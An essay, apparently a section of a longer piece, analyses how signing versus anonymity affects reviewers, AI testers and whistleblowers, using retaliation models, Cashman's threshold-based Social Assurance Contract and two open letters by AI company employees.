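Being identifiable can also make people do more. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played a video game in groups of five. Players earned money by picking apples, but the apples stopped growing if nobody cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning helped everyone but took time away from picking, so each player would have preferred the others to do it.

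Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a different color and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. In another seven, the other players all looked alike and the display showed each player only their own cleaning. When players were identifiable, groups cleaned significantly more, earned more, and took turns at the river more often.

No one learned anyone's real name, so "identifiable" meant only that players could track each other during the game. The experimenters also changed two things at once, so the display may have helped by showing players when it was their turn, whether or not they cared about their reputations. All the players had already signed up, so the experiment measured how much they contributed, not whether being identifiable made them willing to join.

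The biggest difference from reviewing is that players who did the work had little reason to fear punishment. Players could pay to fine one another, but hardly anyone has a motive to fine the person cleaning the river. If anything, being identifiable exposed those who did nothing. A reviewer who does her job well may have to tell an author that his paper is wrong, which gives him a motive to punish her.

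### Credit against retaliation

The findings are consistent with each other if naming a reviewer brings her credit and a risk of retaliation that depends on what she writes. Suppose credit for a signed report is worth 1 to her, a favorable report carries no risk, and a critical report carries a 10% chance of losing 20.

| | Favorable report | Critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from signing | +1 | +1 |
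| Expected retaliation | 0 | −2 |
| Net effect of signing | +1 | −1 |

If the reviewer can decide whether to sign after writing her report, as Elsevier's reviewers could, she signs only favorable reports. If she has to decide before reading the paper, as at the *BMJ*, signing is worth 1 − 2f to her, where f is the chance that her report will be critical. She should agree to sign only if f is below one half. Once she has agreed, she can avoid the expected loss of 2 by softening a critical report, which would explain why named reviewers recommend rejection less often.

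An auditor who goes looking for faults might have f = 0.8, which makes signing worth −0.6. Requiring names would then drive away the auditors who expect to find the most problems and keep those who expect to find few. But if an employer or insurer limited her possible loss to 5, a signed critical report would be worth +0.5, and she would sign. Such protection may partly explain why most security researchers in Doe and Whittaker's survey sign their reports. Another way to lower the risk is to release names only once enough people have signed.

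### What anonymity costs

Reviewers can abuse their role more easily when they are anonymous. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans list complaints that some anonymous reviewers delay or block work they disagree with, promote the work of allies, or steal ideas from the papers they read. An editor who knows the reviewer's name can punish this but has to notice it first, and the author is often more likely to notice it. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 61 people suggested naming all reviewers, or at least the worst offenders.

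Anonymity also hides conflicts of interest. Some survey respondents complained that anonymous public comments let authors praise their own papers and rivals attack them. The *BMJ* required reviewers to sign their reviews and declare competing interests, and barred them from sending the editor extra comments in secret. A declaration is more useful with a name attached, because readers can check it.

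The biggest drawback of anonymity in AI oversight may be that readers have less reason to believe an anonymous report. Suppose that half of all anonymous warnings about a chatbot come from independent testers, who are right 90% of the time, and half from the developer's competitors, who are right 50% of the time. A reader who cannot tell them apart should give any one warning a 70% chance of being right. A good tester who hides her name therefore loses credit for her warning and also makes it less likely to change anything, which lowers p in the participation condition.

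An organizer can recover some of this trust by vouching for the tester's skill and independence. Readers then have to trust the organizer, and in a small field even a short description of the tester may identify her.

A reviewer's name also matters less when others can check the finding. If an anonymous tester publishes a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to pick a lock, anyone with an account can try it. But if a tester reports that a company's managers ignored warnings, readers have little to go on except who she is.

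## Revealing names only when enough people have signed

A warning is more credible when an employee signs it, but the first person to sign is also the easiest to punish. Thirty colleagues who signed together would be more credible, and the company would find it harder to dismiss them all. But if each of them waits for the others to sign first, none of them will.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab reports that over 70% of whistleblower complaints are dismissed or withdrawn without any action, and that a person who speaks up alone is easy to ignore or discredit. The figure doesn't show how many complaints failed because only one person made them, but a low chance of being taken seriously is another reason not to be the first to come forward.

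### How the contract works

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, proposes what he calls a Social Assurance Contract. An organizer writes a statement, decides who may sign it and sets a minimum number of signatures. An administrator checks the signatures and keeps them private. If enough people sign, the administrator publishes all the names together. If not, no names appear, and the administrator destroys the list. With V for the set of people who have signed, |V| for their number and K for the threshold, the rule is:

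published names = V if |V| ≥ K, and none if |V| < K.

Revealing names only when enough people have signed works like refundable pledges in crowdfunding, except that people pledge their names instead of money. The table compares this method with three other ways of showing support, assuming a threshold of 20 signatures.

| Method | What the public learns | Names published if 10 take part | Names published if 30 take part |
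|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Who supports the statement | 10 | 30 |
| Anonymous survey | Roughly how many support it | 0 | 0 |
| Certified count | Exactly how many verified people support it | 0 | 0 |
| Social Assurance Contract | Who supports it, or nothing | 0 | 30 |

In a certified count, which Cashman calls a "credible poll", the organizer checks that every supporter belongs to the right group and endorses the exact statement. A number may be enough if somebody with power, such as a company's board, will act on it. But a journalist or regulator would have nobody to question. The count also doesn't solve the employee's problem, because she learns that 25 colleagues agree with her but not whether they will sign.

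### Thirty employees and one letter

Suppose thirty employees of an AI company believe that it misled an outside evaluator. Five will say so publicly whatever happens, perhaps because they are about to leave. Each of the other 25 values speaking publicly at 4 (V + pB in the participation condition). The company has limited time and goodwill for retaliation, so it can inflict a total expected loss of 60, which it spreads evenly over everyone whose name it sees. Signing a contract with a threshold of 20 also takes each person 0.5 in effort, whether or not the list appears.

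| People who sign | Loss to each if the names are public | Net value of signing an open letter | Net value of signing the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 3 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 2 | +2 | +1.5 |

An open letter can end with all of the 25 signing or none of them. Each will stay silent if she expects the others to, because signing in a group of six would leave her 6 worse off, but all of them gain by signing if they expect everyone to sign. An employee who thinks that either all the others or only the committed five will sign needs to be at least 75% sure that everyone will before she signs. Under the contract she needs to be only 25% sure, because a failed attempt leaves her 0.5 worse off instead of 6.

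The contract does not guarantee success, though. Someone who is certain that the others won't sign can save 0.5 by staying out as well.

### How the model selects one outcome

To predict which outcome occurs, Cashman uses what economists call a global game. A number called the state measures how favorable conditions are. When the state is higher, more people are committed to speaking and more people in total are available to join. Nobody sees the state exactly, but everyone has a slightly inaccurate private impression of it.

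Someone with a very bad impression stays out, because even full participation would not make her safe. Someone with a very good impression joins, because she expects the committed people alone to reach the threshold and protect her. Someone whose impression is slightly better than very bad can work out that everyone more pessimistic will stay out, so joining is too risky for her as well. Similar reasoning works downward from the most optimistic people. When the private errors are tiny, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and people join only if their impression is above it.

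A person exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the others are more or less optimistic than she is. She therefore treats every level of participation among them, from none to all, as equally likely, and joins if the average result is positive. For the thirty employees, the average over every group size from 6 to 30 is −0.11 for the open letter and +0.19 for the contract, so she would sign only the contract.

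### A small gain in the paper's example

In Cashman's numerical example, the state runs from 0 to 1. People join when it is at least 0.618 under the contract, and at least 0.643 in the open. The two thresholds differ by 0.025, so the contract would change people's decisions about one time in 40 if every state were equally likely. The example's inputs are illustrative, so this is not an estimate for any real workplace.

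Within that narrow range, the contract makes a large difference. At a state of 0.63, 48% of the population would speak openly, while 70% would sign the contract and have their names published. In worse states, the contract can produce less public support than an open letter. At 0.5, the 40% who are committed would sign an open letter, but they fall short of the contract's 60% threshold, so none of their names would be published. They could still publish their own letter afterwards.

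The gain depends heavily on the burden of signing, which in the example is one twentieth of what a signer gains from speaking publicly. According to the paper's formulas, cutting this burden to a quarter of that level would lower the contract's cutoff to about 0.557 and more than triple the gain, while raising it by a little under half would eliminate the gain. An organizer might therefore achieve more by making the form quick to fill out than by adjusting the threshold.

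### When the advantage disappears

Signing is a burden if people have to prove who they are and spend time deciding whether to trust the administrator. In the example with thirty employees, the person at the cutoff would stay out if that burden were greater than about 0.69, instead of 0.5.

A threshold can also be too high. If the organizer asked for 40 names when only 30 people agree with the statement, signers would go to the trouble of signing for nothing. Cashman's reasoning also requires a committed group that could reach the threshold by itself under the best conditions. Otherwise even the most optimistic person has to rely on others who are just as unsure, and the argument for joining lacks a first step.

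A threshold that is too low does not protect the people who sign. With a threshold of 10, a list of ten names could appear, and each signer would lose 6 for a benefit of 4. The smallest safe list in the example has 15 names, so the organizer should set the threshold to at least 15. If 20 people were already committed, others could safely join them in an open letter, and the contract would only add the burden of signing.

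All of this assumes that each person faces less retaliation in a larger group. Cashman says this has to be checked in each case, because an employer might punish each additional signer just as easily, or react more harshly to a larger group. The assumption is fairly plausible for engineers, since a company that fires thirty of them loses thirty people's work. It is much less plausible for the independent researchers who fear losing their accounts, because a developer can suspend thirty accounts almost as easily as one.

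The contract is also a poor fit when one report is enough. The contract depends on people becoming more willing to sign as others do, but in this situation, known as the volunteer's dilemma, each additional volunteer makes the next one less necessary.

### Organizers who leak and signers who recant

An employee may suspect that the contract is a trap and the organizer will give the list to her employer. In the example with thirty employees, she would lose 10 from a leak, because only the five committed colleagues would be publicly standing with her. The person at the cutoff should therefore refuse to sign if she thinks the chance of a trap is 2% or more. In Cashman's own example, his formula implies that a chance of about 1.6% is enough to cancel the contract's advantage over speaking openly. Both examples require a lot of trust in an administrator whom most signers have never met.

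A law firm, regulator or union could hold the list, but signers would then depend on one organization. The alternative is to encrypt the signatures and split the key among several trustees, so that none of them can read the list alone. Researchers have built prototypes of similar systems, including a secret petition that opens once enough people have signed. Cashman says his full design still has to be built and audited. A company that learns of a failed campaign might look for the people behind it, so the organizer may need to keep the campaign secret as well as the names.

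Signers can also cause trouble. Someone might sign in bad faith to push the list over the threshold, then disown the statement as soon as it appears and leave the others exposed. If the smallest safe group is 15 and up to five people might recant, the organizer should wait for 20 signatures. When the risk is a share of signers instead of a fixed number, the threshold should be

K = b + (m − b) / (1 − f),

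where b is the number of signers who will certainly stand by the statement, m is the smallest safe group, and f is the largest share of the rest who might recant. With b = 5, m = 15 and f = 1/3, the threshold is again 20. The extra names are necessary only if an employer stops pursuing people who recant. If it goes after everyone on the original list, those who recanted still absorb part of the retaliation.

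### Allegation escrows

Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a related system in *Information Escrows*. A victim of sexual harassment could leave a complaint with an intermediary, who would send it to the authorities only after receiving at least one more allegation against the same person. This reduces what they call the first-mover disadvantage, and they also discuss using it for corporate and public whistleblowing.

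An escrow of this kind needs far fewer people than a public letter. Two engineers who separately report that their company hid the same test result are much harder to dismiss than one, and their names could go to a regulator without becoming public. But a complaint stays sealed if nobody else comes forward, so an engineer who alone knows about an urgent danger should not put her warning in an escrow that waits for a second report. A threshold for publishing names has the same drawback, so both methods are better suited to long-running problems that several people can see.

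### Evidence from workplace complaints

Cashman's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment with people. He suggests laboratory and field tests that would vary the threshold, the size of the committed group and how much people trust the administrator.

Some evidence supports one link in the argument, that people complain more when they have less to lose. Cashman cites *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2021) for the finding that lower retaliation costs increase employee complaints. The study concerns unemployment insurance and workplace safety inspections. Unemployment benefits reduce L in the participation condition because a worker fired for complaining still has some income.

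This supports the idea that more people take part in oversight when they are protected, but it doesn't test whether a larger group protects them, or whether they would trust an administrator with their names. Unemployment benefits would also replace little of what an AI researcher with valuable shares could lose.

Less retaliation may not be enough either. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programs or doubt that a regulator will investigate. A contract could help with that doubt if a regulator takes thirty named people more seriously than one, but employees would still have to know about the contract.

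### Two letters by AI company staff

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Their requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns and an end to retaliation against whistleblowers, according to TechRepublic.

Seven of the thirteen gave their names, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, listed a current job at an AI developer. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two of the seven former OpenAI employees. According to Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, departing employees who criticized OpenAI would have lost all the equity they had already earned under the non-disparagement clauses that Vox had reported. Altman had promised in May to change the agreement, so the risk to former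 employees was probably smaller by the time the letter appeared, but current employees could still lose their jobs.

The named former employees resemble the committed group in Cashman's model, since they were willing to appear on a short list. The four anonymous signers at OpenAI might have given their names on a longer list, but nobody knows how many colleagues would have joined them. Their signatures added to the count but probably did little to protect the named signers, because the company could not tell whom else to blame.

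The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries that give only the signer's employer. If the organizers checked where the anonymous signers worked, their entries are close to a certified count.

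The share of signers who stayed anonymous fell from 46% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The drop is consistent with safety in numbers, but it is weak evidence because the second letter was also much less dangerous to sign. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More surprisingly, 267 people withheld their names from a letter that their own bosses supported. Some may have feared later consequences, while others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

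There is no sign that the organizers of either letter promised to withhold the names if too few people signed, so neither letter should count as a test of a Social Assurance Contract. The 2026 letter appeared with more than a thousand signers at once, so most of them were never on a short public list. But Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating, so a company that opposed it could have started asking who was involved.

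By the next day, the number of signers had risen to 1,224, thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 90 new signers could see that they would be joining a large group, though they may also have first heard of the letter in the news.

Even a long list of signatories protects people only from punishment for signing. Jasmine Wang signed the 2026 letter by name, and OpenAI still dismissed her that autumn in the separate dispute over sensitive information. An engineer who answers an evaluator's questions about an incident acts alone, even if many colleagues signed a letter with her.
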